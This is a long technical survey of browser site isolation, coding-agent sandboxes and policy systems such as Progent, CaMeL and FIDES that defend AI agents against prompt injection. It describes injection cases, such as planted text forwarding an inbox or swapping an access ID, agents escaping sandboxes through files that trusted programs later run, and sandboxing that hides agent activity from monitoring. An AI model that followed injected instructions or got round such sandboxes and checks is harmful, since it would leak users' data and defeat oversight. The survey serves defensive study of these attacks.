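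Reis and colleagues found 94 reported Chrome flaws from 2014 to 2018 that let attackers get around the same-origin policy. Site Isolation's design counters such flaws, though it has gaps, such as images. Chrome received nine such reports in the six months before Site Isolation's release and two in the six months after. The numbers are small, and researchers may have turned to other targets once these flaws became less valuable.

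Some of them looked for ways around Site Isolation itself. By late 2019 Google had fixed bypasses in its handling of payments, offline storage and several other features, according to PortSwigger's *Confining untrustworthy code*.

### Why the unit was the site

Isolating each origin would have been stricter, but it was incompatible with an old feature of the web. Scripts on two hosts in the same domain, such as `shop.example.com` and `pay.example.com`, can make the browser treat their open pages as one origin. The scripts can then work directly on each other's pages, which requires the pages to share a process. Up to 13.4% of page loads used this feature, and the browser cannot tell in advance which ones will. Isolating sites instead puts both hosts in the same process from the start, and Chrome needs fewer processes overall.

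The disadvantage is that hosts within a site are not protected from each other. This would be dangerous on a service like GitHub Pages, where strangers publish under addresses such as `a.github.io` and `b.github.io`. Mozilla's *Introducing Firefox’s new Site Isolation Security Architecture* (2021) explains that browsers consult a volunteer-maintained list of domains too general to identify a site. Because `github.io` is on the list, those two addresses get separate processes.

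In April 2021, Firefox still divided all websites among eight shared processes, so a bank's site and an attacker's could end up in the same one. Firefox's version of site isolation, called Fission, also gives each site its own process, including sites embedded in frames. Mozilla was testing it on desktop computers that May, before a wider release.

Phones have less memory than desktops and usually have fewer active pages that could share a process. Chromium's *Site Isolation Design Document* records that Chrome 77 for Android isolated only the sites that users log into. This helped against Spectre, but unlike the desktop version, it was not meant to withstand an attacker who had full control of a renderer.

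### Escapes from 2025 to 2026

An attacker who has taken control of a renderer usually needs another flaw to reach the rest of the computer, and in some recent cases that flaw was in the broker. In March 2025 the security company Kaspersky found attackers escaping Chrome's sandbox on Windows. SecurityWeek reported that the attack targeted media outlets, educational institutions and government bodies in Russia and was probably state-sponsored.

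The fault was in the software that carries messages between Chrome's processes. Kaspersky described a "logical error" at the boundary between the sandbox and Windows, as quoted in Help Net Security's *Critical Firefox, Tor Browser sandbox escape flaw fixed (CVE-2025-2857)*. SC Media explained that Chrome could provide an incorrect handle, a reference that lets a process use a file or other Windows object.

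Firefox's developers then checked their own code and found a similar error. In both browsers, the privileged process was a confused deputy. In Firefox, a compromised process could cause it to return "an unintentionally powerful handle" (Mozilla, 2025). Mozilla released a fix the same week, and there was no sign that anyone had exploited the Firefox flaw.

Memory errors outside the page-drawing code can also provide the second step of an attack. The Cyber Security Agency of Singapore's *Active Exploitation of Zero-Day Vulnerability in Google Chrome* (2026) describes one in the component that lets web pages use the graphics processor. An attacker who had already taken control of a renderer could use this error to run further code, and attackers were reportedly doing so before Google released a fix in spring 2026.

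Contests can reveal escapes that criminals may not have found. Childs (2026) reported in *Pwn2Own Berlin 2026* that a researcher known as Orange Tsai combined four logic errors to escape the sandbox of Microsoft Edge, which is based on Chromium. Memory-safe programming languages prevent most memory errors, but using one would not by itself have prevented these logic errors.

The prize was $175,000, and no other award that day exceeded $50,000, so the organisers evidently consider browser escapes difficult. But contests are weak evidence of how common such flaws are, because researchers choose their targets and sometimes withdraw. Two planned attacks on Firefox's renderer were withdrawn that same day.

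News reports on browser attacks often include ones that do not escape the sandbox. ThaiCERT's *Google Patches First Actively Exploited Chrome Zero-Day of 2026* (2026) describes a zero-day, a flaw that attackers exploit before a fix is available, in the code that handles page styles. The flaw let attackers run code only inside the sandbox. SecurityWeek noted that they would probably need another flaw to take over the computer, but could still steal data from the browser. Site Isolation should limit most of that theft to one site.

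The totals also vary with the source. ThaiCERT counted eight exploited Chrome zero-days in 2025, while SecurityWeek found six in Google's list and seven in the US government's. Kovacs (2026), in *Chrome Update Patches Exploited XML Zero-Day, Eighth This Year*, reports eight for 2026 as of 10 November.

In *Look What You Made Us Patch*, Charrier, Sadowski and colleagues (2026) tracked 90 zero-days across all products that attackers exploited in 2025. ITPro's *Organizations hit by 90 zero-day vulnerabilities last year* reports from the same research that attacks through browsers fell to a historical low. Better isolation may be one reason. Attackers may also have found easier targets, since zero-days in business products reached a record high. The figures leave out attacks that nobody detected.

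Browsers themselves still contain many flaws. Chrome 158, released in November 2026, fixed 204 security issues, six of them critical. Arntz (2026) reports in *Chrome patches six critical flaws, two found with AI's help* that AI helped find two of the six.

### A sandbox inside the renderer

The developers of V8, Chrome's JavaScript engine, reported in 2024 that every Chrome attack caught in real use from 2021 to 2023 began with a memory error in a renderer. In 60% of those cases, the flaw was in V8.

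Rewriting V8 in a memory-safe language would not solve the problem. V8 compiles scripts into machine code as they run, and a logic error in one of its compilers can make that code unsafe whatever language the compiler is written in. For example, the error might cause the compiler to remove a check on an array's length even though the length may have changed. Turning off the compilers would not be enough either, since about half of the exploited flaws were elsewhere in the engine.

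The developers therefore assumed that attackers would corrupt V8's memory and tried to confine the damage to it. The V8 sandbox reserves one terabyte of address space for the objects that scripts create. Inside the sandbox, V8 replaces ordinary pointers, which can refer to any address in the process, with 40-bit distances from the start of the reserved region. A 40-bit distance covers exactly one terabyte, so any value an attacker writes there still leads to a place inside the region. To use something outside, V8 looks up its address in a protected table.

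The sandbox slows typical workloads by about 1% or less. It is also unusually easy to test, because developers can build a version of V8 that gives a test program full control of the memory inside the sandbox, then check whether the program can affect anything outside it.

According to Groß, in *Sandboxing V8*, an attacker who exploits a V8 flaw must also escape both the V8 sandbox and Chrome's own sandbox. However, in 2024 the developers did not yet consider the V8 sandbox a strong boundary. Most of the escapes they had found were simple errors, such as a missing check on a number, and existing tools can prevent many of these. *The V8 Sandbox*, a conference talk by Groß in January 2026, still discussed the difficulty of adding a boundary to an existing program and the prospect of hardware support.

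### What made browser isolation work

Site Isolation is in effect a mandatory policy, because a web page cannot change it. The broker takes each site's label from its address and applies the same few rules to every site, so nobody has to write rules for individual sites or maintain long lists of them as in SELinux. The main thing people maintain by hand is the list of shared domains such as `github.io`. This approach depends on web content arriving from an address that the browser itself has contacted.

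Google could also move the boundary when the threat changed. The 2008 design protected the user's files, Site Isolation protected sites from one another, and the V8 sandbox added a boundary within a single process. The original division into processes helped because the existing broker could carry out new checks. It also helped that the web had developed so that frames from different sites could interact only in limited ways, mostly asynchronously, so few pages behaved differently once the frames were in separate processes.

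Google controlled the whole browser, so it could introduce isolation gradually. It first separated websites from browser extensions, a step that affected about 1% of page loads. It then let companies isolate chosen sites, and later tested full isolation on a share of users. Few makers of security software can run experiments on that scale or pay for five years of work.

Fast updates matter because all these boundaries have had flaws. Reis, Barth and Pizano warned in *Browser Security* (2009) that many people kept using old versions long after a fix was available. Chrome updates itself, and in November 2026 Google fixed an exploited flaw on the Monday after it was reported on a Friday. Bailey points out in *CVE-2026-125350* (2026) that such a fix has no effect until the user restarts the browser, and some laptops stay open for weeks. Relying on fast updates is still a very different approach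 from the Orange Book's.

Compatibility with existing websites limited how strict the rules could be. The DarpaBrowser, a capability-based research design from 2002, let a page open only the addresses in its own links, which broke sites that choose addresses with a script. Before releasing Chrome, its developers ran 10,115 compatibility tests and visited the 500 most popular sites by hand. Site Isolation leaves out images and lets doubtful files through to avoid breaking existing sites.

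If the pump buyer's agent used a browser, these protections would stop a supplier's page from reading the buyer's bank account in another tab. But the same-origin policy does not stop users from copying information from one site to another, or an agent from doing so on a user's behalf. If a supplier's page persuades the agent to type a confidential price into a form, the browser treats this as an ordinary action by the user. Google has tried to address this problem in Chrome with Agent Origin Sets.

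## Coding agents move into operating-system sandboxes, 2023 to 2026

A coding agent needs much of what a browser keeps away from web pages, including the user's files, a shell and often the network. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, at first relied on users to supervise this access. It could read files freely but needed the user's approval to change a file, run a shell command or use the network. Anthropic thought this was workable because most users were developers, who could read a command and judge whether it was safe.

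Anthropic reports that people paid less attention to each request as the number grew, and that this "approval fatigue" appeared within weeks. The 93% approval rate does not by itself prove carelessness, since most of the requests may have been harmless. Experienced users turned on automatic approval about twice as often as new ones, but they also interrupted the agent more often. They had mostly stopped checking individual steps and intervened only when the work seemed to be going wrong. This kind of oversight becomes harder as agents write longer commands and people run several agents at once.

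*Implementing a secure sandbox for local agents*, by Betts, Gaitonde and Haugland, describes the same fatigue among users of Cursor, a code editor with a built-in agent. Windows users of Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, had an even worse choice in September 2025. They could approve nearly every command, including those that only read files, or let the agent do anything without asking, according to Wiesen's *Building a safe, effective sandbox to enable Codex on Windows*.

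### From prompts to enforced limits

Anthropic added a sandbox to Claude Code in October 2025 so that most commands could run without a permission prompt. Its *Beyond permission prompts* reports that this cut prompts by 84% in internal use. Cursor's developers report that sandboxed agents stop 40% less often than unsandboxed ones, and that about a third of requests on supported systems run in the sandbox.

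Both figures come from the products' makers, and the products ask for permission in different circumstances, so the percentages are hard to compare. They also measure convenience more than safety, since a company could cut prompts by 100% without adding a sandbox.

A sandbox has to restrict access to both files and the network. An agent with unrestricted network access could send out any password file it can read, and an agent that can change any file could alter the system to regain network access.

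Anthropic also offers an "auto mode", in which a second model reviews commands in place of the user. The second model wrongly blocks about 0.4% of harmless commands and misses about 17% of actions that go beyond what the user wanted. Anthropic therefore recommends using auto mode inside a sandbox, not as a substitute for one.

### Anthropic's three arrangements

By May 2026 Anthropic was using a different kind of isolation for each of three products. The chat site claude.ai runs code in a container on Anthropic's servers, Claude Code runs commands in a sandbox on the user's computer, and Claude Cowork, an agent for office work, uses a virtual machine on the user's computer.

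| | claude.ai | Claude Code | Claude Cowork |
|---|---|---|---|
| Isolation | gVisor container | Seatbelt on a Mac, bubblewrap on Linux | Virtual machine with its own Linux kernel |
| User's files within reach | None on the user's computer | Can read most of the computer and write in the project folder | A folder the user selects, and Claude's settings folder |
| User's credentials | Out of reach on the user's computer | On the same computer, and readable unless the user blocks them | In the computer's own password store, outside the virtual machine |
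| Can anything outside grant an exception? | Anthropic describes no such exception | Yes, a process outside the sandbox decides for each command | Not in the first version |

The container on claude.ai lasts for one session. It limits the damage an agent can do, but it also prevents the agent from working on files where the user keeps them. Its main purpose is to protect Anthropic's servers and isolate customers from one another, so most of the security work before launch was conventional.

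Cowork's typical user cannot judge a shell command, and Anthropic did not want safety to depend on that user's approval. Cowork's virtual machine has six main isolation mechanisms. Two operate outside its kernel, so they would still work if the agent gained full control of the machine. The user's credentials never enter the virtual machine. Instead, it receives a token with limited powers for each session, which an administrator can revoke without affecting the user's own login.

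Users can make a folder read-only, writable, or writable without permission to delete. If the pump buyer gave Cowork the folder with the spreadsheet, the last setting would stop the agent from deleting the file but presumably not from overwriting the confidential prices in it.

In the first version of Cowork, the whole agent ran inside the virtual machine, and no outside process could let a command run outside it. Claude Code does have such a process, and a persuasive injected instruction or a tired user can get it to run a command without the sandbox. But if Cowork's virtual machine failed to start, the whole product stopped working, so the agent could not help the user find the problem.

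Anthropic therefore moved the scaffolding around the model onto the user's computer. Code that the agent writes still runs in the virtual machine, which limits its access to files and the network, so Anthropic considers the effect on security minimal. However, the boundary now also depends on the scaffolding, which handles the model's output from outside the virtual machine. Anthropic also moved out local tool servers, programs that connect an agent to other software such as databases. It treats them like any other program that a user chooses to install.

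### What Claude Code's sandbox covers

Claude Code's sandbox is off until somebody turns it on, according to Anthropic's documentation from October 2026. Suppose a developer has done so and asks the agent to run a project's tests, which need to download a package:

1. Claude Code starts the test command in the sandbox. On Linux the command gets a network namespace with no connection to the outside. On a Mac, Seatbelt blocks nearly every connection except the one to a proxy, a program outside the sandbox that relays network traffic.
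2. The tests can write to the project folder and a temporary folder. The same limits apply to every program that the tests start.
3. The tests ask for the package. The proxy checks the name of the host against a list of permitted domains, which is empty at first, so Claude Code asks the developer whether to allow it.
4. If a command fails because of the sandbox, the model may ask to run it again outside, with all of the developer's permissions. The developer normally has to approve this, but Claude Code skips the prompt if an existing rule already allows the command.

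The sandbox applies only to shell commands. The agent's own tools for reading files and fetching web pages follow separate permission rules, so a developer who blocks shell commands from reading a folder has not blocked the agent's file reader. Local tool servers also run outside the sandbox, with the user's full access.

If the computer lacks a component that the sandbox needs, Claude Code by default runs commands without the sandbox. Administrators can make the program refuse to start instead, and can stop it from retrying commands outside the sandbox. Users cannot override those settings, but they can still add to some lists of exceptions, including the list of commands that always run outside the sandbox.

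Sandboxed commands can read credential files by default, and Anthropic supplies no built-in list of files to block. A developer can block individual files or, on Linux, show the command a placeholder instead of the secret in a file. The proxy inserts the real value when a request goes to an approved server, so the command can log in to a service without access to the secret. This works only if the proxy decrypts the request, which it does not do by default. If the pattern meant to locate the secret in a file matches nothing, the whole file stays readable by default.

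### Codex and Cursor

Codex uses its sandbox by default. OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security* distinguishes the sandbox, which determines what a command can do, from the approval policy, which determines when the agent must ask for approval. On the user's computer, commands can normally write only in the project folder and temporary folders, and cannot use the network. Codex uses Seatbelt for sandboxing on macOS, and bubblewrap and seccomp on Linux.

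The cloud version of Codex starts with a setup phase that can use the network and secrets to install software. OpenAI's system then removes the secrets and starts the agent, which works offline unless the user allows internet access. When Codex runs on the user's computer, its web search uses OpenAI's stored copies of pages by default. This makes it harder for an attacker to get new instructions to the agent, but OpenAI still advises users to treat the results as untrusted.

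Windows gave OpenAI the most trouble. Wiesen considered three existing mechanisms and rejected all of them:

- AppContainer, Windows's own sandbox for apps, suits programs whose needs the developer knows in advance. A coding agent may run almost any tool.
- Windows Sandbox provides a disposable virtual desktop. The agent had to work on the user's real files and tools, and home editions of Windows do not include this feature.
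- Integrity levels, which Internet Explorer 7 had used, would have required OpenAI to mark the project folder as low integrity. Every other low-integrity program on the computer could then have written to it too.

Wiesen's first working version needed no administrator rights. It restricted file writes properly, but it blocked the network mainly by giving common tools settings that sent their traffic to a dead end. A program that ignored those settings could still connect, so the block, which Wiesen calls "advisory", failed Anderson's old requirement that the system check every access.

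The current version runs commands under separate Windows user accounts. A firewall rule blocks all outgoing traffic from one of these accounts, regardless of which program sends it. An administrator has to approve the setup, and the design needs two additional programs, one to configure the accounts and one to start commands under them.

Cursor's developers also wanted agents to work on the user's real files. On the Mac, they rejected virtual machines because they were too slow to start and used too much memory, and containers because they run only Linux programs. They chose Seatbelt, although Apple has formally discouraged its use since 2016. On Linux, they used Landlock and seccomp directly, partly because no existing tool could hide the files that a user tells Cursor to ignore. On Windows, Cursor runs its Linux sandbox inside the Windows Subsystem for Linux.

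At first, agents in Cursor's tests often kept rerunning the same blocked command. They recovered much better after the developers changed the error messages to name the restriction and sometimes suggest asking for more permissions. Anthropic took the opposite approach in the first version of Cowork, where the agent was not told it was in a sandbox. This information would have been less useful there because the agent had nobody outside the sandbox to ask. Cursor's messages help agents finish their work, but they also lead to permission requests that a tired user may approve.

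Companies can take some of these decisions away from users. OpenAI (2026) describes how it runs Codex for its own staff. Administrators forbid running it without a sandbox, allow a list of network destinations and require approval for unfamiliar ones. Employees cannot change these requirements, which makes them a mandatory policy in the sense that Loscocco and colleagues proposed in 1998. The policy makes exceptions for convenience, such as letting some commands that only read project information run outside the sandbox without approval.

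### Sandlock and OpenShell

A fixed policy works poorly when a task needs different permissions at different stages. Installing packages requires network access, but running the tests afterwards often does not. Sandlock, a Linux sandbox by Wang and Zheng, addresses this by splitting its rules into two groups.

Through Landlock and seccomp, the kernel enforces the rules that Sandlock can set before a command starts, such as which folders the command may read or change and which system calls it may never use. A small supervisor outside the sandbox controls the rest while the command runs, including which computer a connection may reach and whether to allow a particular web request. If neither the kernel nor the supervisor can safely determine whether to allow an operation, Sandlock denies it.

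The supervisor can also let the software that runs the agent tighten the rules during a run. For example, that software can withdraw network access for the rest of the run when the test program starts. Sandlock freezes every process that could alter the new program's arguments before reading them, which prevents the check-then-use race that Garfinkel described. Wang and Zheng warn against relying on a program's name as a barrier, since hostile code can rename itself. They use the name only to decide when to tighten the sandbox's limits.

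Sandlock can keep a command's file changes in a separate layer until the user accepts or discards them, but it cannot take back data already sent over the network.

Wang and Zheng measured how much Sandlock slows programs on one ordinary computer. It added about 5 milliseconds to the start of a command, and a trivial command finished about 44 times faster than in Docker. Redis, a database that handles many small requests, processed about 75,000 requests per second both in Sandlock and without a sandbox, and about 76% as many in Docker. Passing network traffic through the supervisor lengthened a short exchange of messages from 20 to 55 microseconds, a negligible delay for an agent whose calls to a language model take at least a tenth of a second.

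They also ran ten checks, such as whether a command could read a file outside its permitted folders, and all ten came out as the policy required. These checks confirm that the rules work in simple cases, but they are little evidence that Sandlock would stop a determined attacker. Wang and Zheng say it is not meant to stop attacks that use kernel flaws or side channels. They recommend a small virtual machine instead for hostile customers who share a machine.

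Sandlock can also split a task into stages with different permissions. In 2023 the programmer Simon Willison proposed using separate language models for untrusted text and for sensitive tools, and Sandlock lets the kernel enforce such designs. One stage might read private files without network access and pass its results to another that can use the network but cannot open those files. The first stage can still put a secret into the results, so somebody has to control what passes between the stages.

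OpenShell, an early-stage project from NVIDIA, focuses more on controlling network access. Red Hat described its layers of protection in July 2026. A proxy checks the destination, port and originating program of each outgoing connection, and can also check the type of web request. It blocks any connection or request that the policy does not list. Landlock restricts the agent's access to files, and the agent runs as a user without special privileges.

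All of these layers depend on the host's kernel. Red Hat therefore tested OpenShell with its own product, which runs each group of containers in a small virtual machine with a separate kernel. It tried two attacks on each of three copies of the same agent. One sent secrets to an outside server, and the other used a flaw, disclosed in 2026, that let an ordinary process corrupt the kernel's shared copies of files in memory.

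| Attack | Virtual machine only | OpenShell only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Send secrets to an outside server | Succeeded | Blocked | Blocked |
| Reach other containers through the kernel flaw | Blocked | Succeeded | Blocked |

Red Hat sells the virtual machine product and chose one attack to suit each layer, so the result was easy to predict. It still shows, contrary to a common assumption, that a virtual machine does not stop an agent from sending secrets over a connection it is allowed to use, even though it is the stronger barrier against escape. For the first attack, the testers ran the harmful command themselves instead of trying to trick the model, which made the test stricter because the model had no chance to refuse.

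### Faults at the border

Many of the published failures of coding-agent sandboxes happened at the boundary between the sandbox and the developer's computer. Some harmful code ran before any sandbox was in place. Developers often download a stranger's project to review it, and the project can contain settings for Claude Code, including commands to run automatically. Claude Code used to read those settings at startup, before asking whether the developer trusted the folder.

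Anthropic received three reports of such flaws between mid-2025 and January 2026, and in response made Claude Code wait for the user's consent before interpreting or running anything in a project's settings. INCIBE's *CVE-2025-59536* (2025), an entry by Spain's national cybersecurity institute, records one such flaw, which Anthropic fixed in version 1.0.111. OSV's *CVE-2026-33068* describes a related flaw, fixed in version 2.1.53, that let a project's settings select a mode without permission prompts and so prevent the question about trust from appearing.

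Until version 2.1.285, a project's own settings could also override a user's choice to turn off the second attempt outside the sandbox.

Another fault involved symbolic links, which had already defeated early versions of Janus. A sandboxed command could create a link in the project folder that pointed outside it. When Claude Code's file tool, which runs outside the sandbox, later wrote to that path, it followed the link without asking the user, which made it a confused deputy. The National Vulnerability Database's *CVE-2026-39861* notes that neither program alone could write outside the folder, but together they could write anywhere the user could. Anthropic fixed the fault in version 2.1.64. It generally advises working out where a link leads before checking whether the path is allowed.

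*The Week of Sandbox Escapes* (Cohen, Lisichkin and Fogel, July 2026) reported that agents in Cursor, Codex and two Google products could usually get around their sandboxes by writing a file that a trusted program outside later ran or loaded. The researchers' employer, Pillar Security, sells protection against such attacks, but the vendors' responses support the findings. The vendors had fixed five of the seven problems, and Google classed the other two as hard to exploit and gave them a lower priority.

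Vendors now make some files in the project folder read-only. Codex protects its own settings and the records of Git, the program that tracks changes to source code. Claude Code also protects the settings of common code editors and the files that a shell runs when it starts. The code editor Zed does not let its agent ask for permission to write to Git's folder, because scripts there run outside the sandbox.

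Like Android's `neverallow` rules, these lists cover only the files that somebody thought of. A developer who installs a new tool that runs files from the project may create a new way out of the sandbox. The protection can also interfere with normal work. In Claude Code, merging two versions of a project can fail if Git needs to replace a protected file.

Anthropic concludes from its own failures that companies should be most suspicious of the parts they build themselves. It reports that gVisor, seccomp and the virtual machine software held up, while its own network proxy let data out through an approved domain. The older components have been attacked and repaired for years, though they too have had serious flaws.

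### What the virtual machine hides

Large companies usually install security software on employees' computers to detect suspicious programs and file changes. This software cannot monitor activity inside Cowork's virtual machine, which it detects only as a single process. The isolation that contains the agent therefore also hides the agent's activity from the company's security staff.

Anthropic lets administrators collect logs from Cowork afterwards, but acknowledges that this does not replace live monitoring. Logs can also fail to reveal an attack. If an injected instruction causes an agent to send data through a service it is allowed to use, the logs show only a successful, authorised request. Anthropic therefore prefers to inspect tool output before the model reads it, although this takes time and does not catch everything.

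At OpenAI, Codex runs directly on employees' computers. Security software reports unusual activity, and Codex's logs record the user's request, the agent's tool calls and any approvals. An AI system compares the two and sends its analysis to the security team, which decides whether the agent did what the employee wanted, made a harmless mistake or needs further investigation.

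## Mandatory policies for what agents do, 2025 and 2026

OpenAI's logs let its security staff judge a tool call after the agent has made it. A rule that refuses bad calls in advance has to describe them in terms that matter to the user, and the kernel lacks the information to do this. When an agent sends an email, the kernel can detect that a process is connecting to a mail server and transmitting data, but not who the recipient is or whether the message contains a confidential price. Nor can it distinguish a payment to a landlord from a payment to a thief. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) makes the same point about sandboxes in general, noting that an injected instruction can still leak data in a plausible message if the rules permit email.

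Rules about an agent's clicks and keystrokes have the same weakness, which Christodorescu and colleagues relate to an old problem called the semantic gap. A tool call is a better place for a check because it has a name and arguments. With `send_money(recipient, amount)`, for example, a monitor between the model and its tools can check who would get the money. This works less well for a shell, a single tool that can do almost anything, so coding agents still need the kernel's rules.

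### Rules on tool calls

*Progent* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025) presents a monitor of this kind. A Progent policy is a list of rules, each of which allows or forbids one tool when its arguments meet certain conditions. Progent applies the "forbid" rules before the "allow" rules and blocks any call that no rule matches. It uses no labels and does not track where an argument came from.

Suppose a user asks an agent to carry out the to-do list in an email from Alice. At first, the policy allows the agent only to search for that email. The list includes posting a summary of recent emails on the chat service Slack, so the agent needs more permissions. One of the recent emails contains an injected instruction to forward the whole inbox to a stranger, which would also require a new permission. Both the legitimate request and the attack reach the agent as text returned by a tool.

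In Progent, a language model proposes each policy change, and a solver, a program that checks logical formulas, compares the new policy with the old one. If the new policy allows only tool calls that the old one already allowed, it takes effect automatically. Otherwise an approver, which may be a person or a fixed setting, has to accept it. The agent's permissions therefore cannot grow without approval, even if an injected instruction has manipulated the model that writes the policy. The design relies on the user's request, the monitor, the solver and the approver being trustworthy.

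Shi and colleagues tested Progent on AgentDojo, a benchmark of office, travel, banking and Slack tasks with instructions planted in the data. Attacks succeeded 39.9% of the time without a defence and 1.0% of the time with Progent. On another benchmark, ASB, the rate fell from 70.3% to 3.9%. Task completion stayed about the same on both. In these tests, Progent automatically approved every new permission to imitate a careless user. This disabled the solver's protection, so the results mostly measure how well the model writes policies.

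Shi and colleagues left out two AgentDojo attacks that steer the agent towards a different but legitimate hotel, because Progent is not meant to stop an attacker who only influences the agent's choice among permitted actions. Similarly, a supplier could use its page to persuade the buyer's agent to favour its pumps without breaking any rule.

SEAgent, by Ji, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Taming Various Privilege Escalation in LLM-Based Agent Systems*, also considers what happened before a call. It gives each tool five labels:

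| Label | Possible values |
|---|---|
| What the tool acts on | local, external, physical |
| Kind of action | read, write, execute |
| Sensitivity of the action | low, moderate, high |
| Integrity of the output | trusted, unfiltered |
| Privacy of the output | general, personal |

In SEAgent, agents have an integrity label, and databases have labels for integrity and privacy. As an agent works, SEAgent keeps a graph of which tools, databases and agents have passed information to which others. Before each tool call, it compares the paths in this graph with its policies. One policy, close to Biba's ban on reading down, blocks any write or execute action of moderate or high sensitivity if unfiltered output from an external tool led to it.

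SEAgent checks policies from most to least specific and applies the first match. If none matches, it allows the call, whereas Progent would block it. A policy can refer the decision to the user, who may allow the same pattern permanently. The rules are therefore mandatory for the agent but not for its user. SEAgent assumes that the tools and their labels are trustworthy and that an agent oversteps only when an attacker's input prompts it to, so harm that originates in the model itself is outside its scope.

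On AgentDojo, no attacks succeeded against SEAgent, while 39.14% succeeded against an unprotected agent. Ji and colleagues measured task completion on other benchmarks. On API-Bank, SEAgent's tool calls were correct slightly more often than the unprotected agent's in tasks with one tool or with three or more, but less often in tasks with two (71% versus 79%). SEAgent wrongly blocked about 5% of the tasks with three or more tools and none of the others. Ji and colleagues also tested teams of agents, but without labels or policies, so those results show only the overhead of the surrounding software. A more useful measure would be how many AgentDojo tasks SEAgent completes with the rules that stopped the attacks.

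In both of the wrongly blocked tasks, the agent had looked something up on Wikipedia and then tried to record health data or book an appointment. Ji and colleagues suggest labelling Wikipedia as trusted, which would remove the false alarms, but anyone can edit Wikipedia.

### Rules on where data came from

CaMeL, which Google DeepMind published in 2025, tracks individual pieces of data. It builds on Willison's proposal for separate models. Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues (2026), in *CaMeLoT*, describe how it works:

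1. A privileged model reads the user's request, but none of the untrusted data, and writes a plan as a short program in a restricted form of Python.
2. An interpreter runs the program and makes the tool calls.
3. If the plan needs something from untrusted text, such as a name in an email, the interpreter passes the text to a quarantined model that has no tools. The answer goes into a variable that the privileged model never sees.
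4. Every value has tags for its sources and for who may read it. Before each tool call, the interpreter runs the policies, which are small Python functions that inspect the call and the tags and return "allow" or "deny".

CaMeL trusts the user's request, the system's own instructions, the interpreter and the output of some tools. An injected instruction can change a variable's value or determine which of the plan's existing branches the program takes, but it cannot add a step.

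A wrong value can do harm even when the agent's plan is correct. Ji and colleagues had a homeowner ask a CaMeL agent to give door access to a daughter, whose ID was in a recent message. Text planted in the message replaced her ID with an attacker's, and the agent followed the plan but gave the attacker access. The tags are meant to prevent this. *The LLMbda Calculus* (2026) gives a similar example, in which the quarantined model extracts an email address from an untrusted message, the address keeps its untrusted label, and the policy checks that label. But a policy that rejected IDs from messages would also have denied the daughter access.

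CaMeL checks its policies as the plan runs, so an agent may do a lot of work before a call fails. CaMeLoT, an extension by Nikolaou and colleagues, checks the whole plan before it runs, for example to ensure that the agent gets approval before it isolates a computer from the network. If the plan fails the check, the privileged model gets a description of the problem and tries to repair the plan. To keep the check manageable, CaMeLoT assumes that a loop may run any number of times, which can make it reject safe plans.

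Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026), in *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, tested CaMeL on a multi-agent version of AgentDojo. Attacks succeeded 12.9% of the time without CaMeL and 0.2% when each agent used it. They turned off the data policies, so the improvement came from separating the plan from untrusted data. The remaining attacks could exploit messages between agents. In one demonstration, a coordinating agent received a summary of job applications, and the summary contained an injected instruction. The agent pasted the summary into its request to a messaging agent, which treated the whole request as coming from its user and emailed the applicants' details to an outsider.

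Peters-Gill and colleagues fixed this by sending instructions and untrusted data between agents through separate channels, after which no attack succeeded. The fix reduced task completion, but only modestly for the strongest models.

FIDES, a Microsoft system by Costa, Köpf and colleagues (2025), in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*, gives each piece of data a label (i, R), where i is "trusted" or "untrusted" and R is the set of people who may read it. If the agent combines data labelled (i₁, R₁) with data labelled (i₂, R₂), the result is trusted only if both are trusted, and its permitted readers are R₁ ∩ R₂. FIDES has two basic policies:

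- The agent may take a consequential action, such as a payment, only if the decision to act and all the arguments are trusted.
- It may send data only if every recipient belongs to R.

An administrator can relax the first policy for particular arguments, for example by letting a message include text from the web if its recipient is trusted.

If the planning model read an untrusted web page, everything it did afterwards would count as untrusted. FIDES therefore puts such data in a variable and shows the planning model only the variable's name. A quarantined model can read the contents and return an answer in a fixed format, such as yes or no. A policy may let the planning model act on a yes-or-no answer from an untrusted source, because one bit is too small to contain an instruction. FIDES treats the user's messages, its own software, the tool descriptions and the labels as trusted.

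FIDES prevents the agent from copying secret data into a message that an unauthorised person can read, but someone who can see which tools the agent uses, and in what order, may still learn a little about the data. Costa and colleagues did not aim for noninterference, which would prevent this, because it would have ruled out most useful work.

With its policies on, FIDES stopped every real attack in its AgentDojo test. With the policies off, 21 attacks succeeded, compared with 152 against an ordinary agent. However, Costa and colleagues had labelled a data field as untrusted if at least one of the benchmark's attacks used it. An administrator would have to choose the labels without knowing where attacks will come from.

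The table gives the percentage of tasks that agents based on GPT-4o, a model from 2024, completed when there was no attack.

| | Office | Travel | Banking | Slack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary agent, no policies | 75.0 | 70.0 | 98.8 | 93.3 |
| Ordinary agent with labels and policies | 37.0 | 73.0 | 37.5 | 20.0 |
| FIDES, policies off | 63.5 | 50.0 | 65.0 | 63.8 |
| FIDES, policies on | 59.0 | 41.0 | 52.5 | 47.6 |

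In three of the four settings, hiding untrusted data let FIDES complete some tasks that the policies would otherwise have blocked, but it still completed far fewer than an agent with no protection. Some failures came from the model, which confused variable names or made unnecessary calls. With o1, a stronger model, FIDES completed 68% of the travel tasks instead of 41%, and today's models would probably do better. Other failures would remain with any model. Many banking tasks require the agent to read a file and follow its instructions, but FIDES blocks the payment once the agent has read the file.

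### A policy for the supplier spreadsheet

Suppose the pump buyer's agent has tools to read chosen columns of the spreadsheet, write in it, search the web, fetch a page and submit a web form. A policy could combine Progent's conditions on arguments with the labels and hidden variables of FIDES:

1. Allow the agent to read the buyer's spreadsheet, but no other file.
2. Allow it to write only in the name, delivery-time and list-price columns of the empty supplier rows.
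3. Allow it to search the web and fetch pages.
4. Block every other call, including web forms.
5. Label the buyer's request as trusted and public, the confidential prices as trusted and readable only within the firm, and everything from the web as untrusted and public.
6. Allow a search or fetch only if the public may read all the data in the request.
7. Allow a write only if the agent's decision to write, and its choice of cell, are trusted. The text that goes into the cell may be untrusted.

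Rule 2 protects the confidential column, which SELinux could not do. Rule 6 stops the agent from putting a confidential price in a web address. Under rule 7, the quarantined model can copy a list price from a supplier's page without the planner reading the page. The price may be false, since none of these rules checks whether a supplier is honest.

Now the agent finds a supplier that shows prices only after a visitor enters the required flow rate in a form. The buyer would gladly share the flow rate, but rule 4 blocks the call. Progent's model could propose a rule that allows the form, and somebody would have to approve it. The proposal would be based on text from the supplier's page, just as it would be if the page had contained an instruction to report what the firm currently pays.

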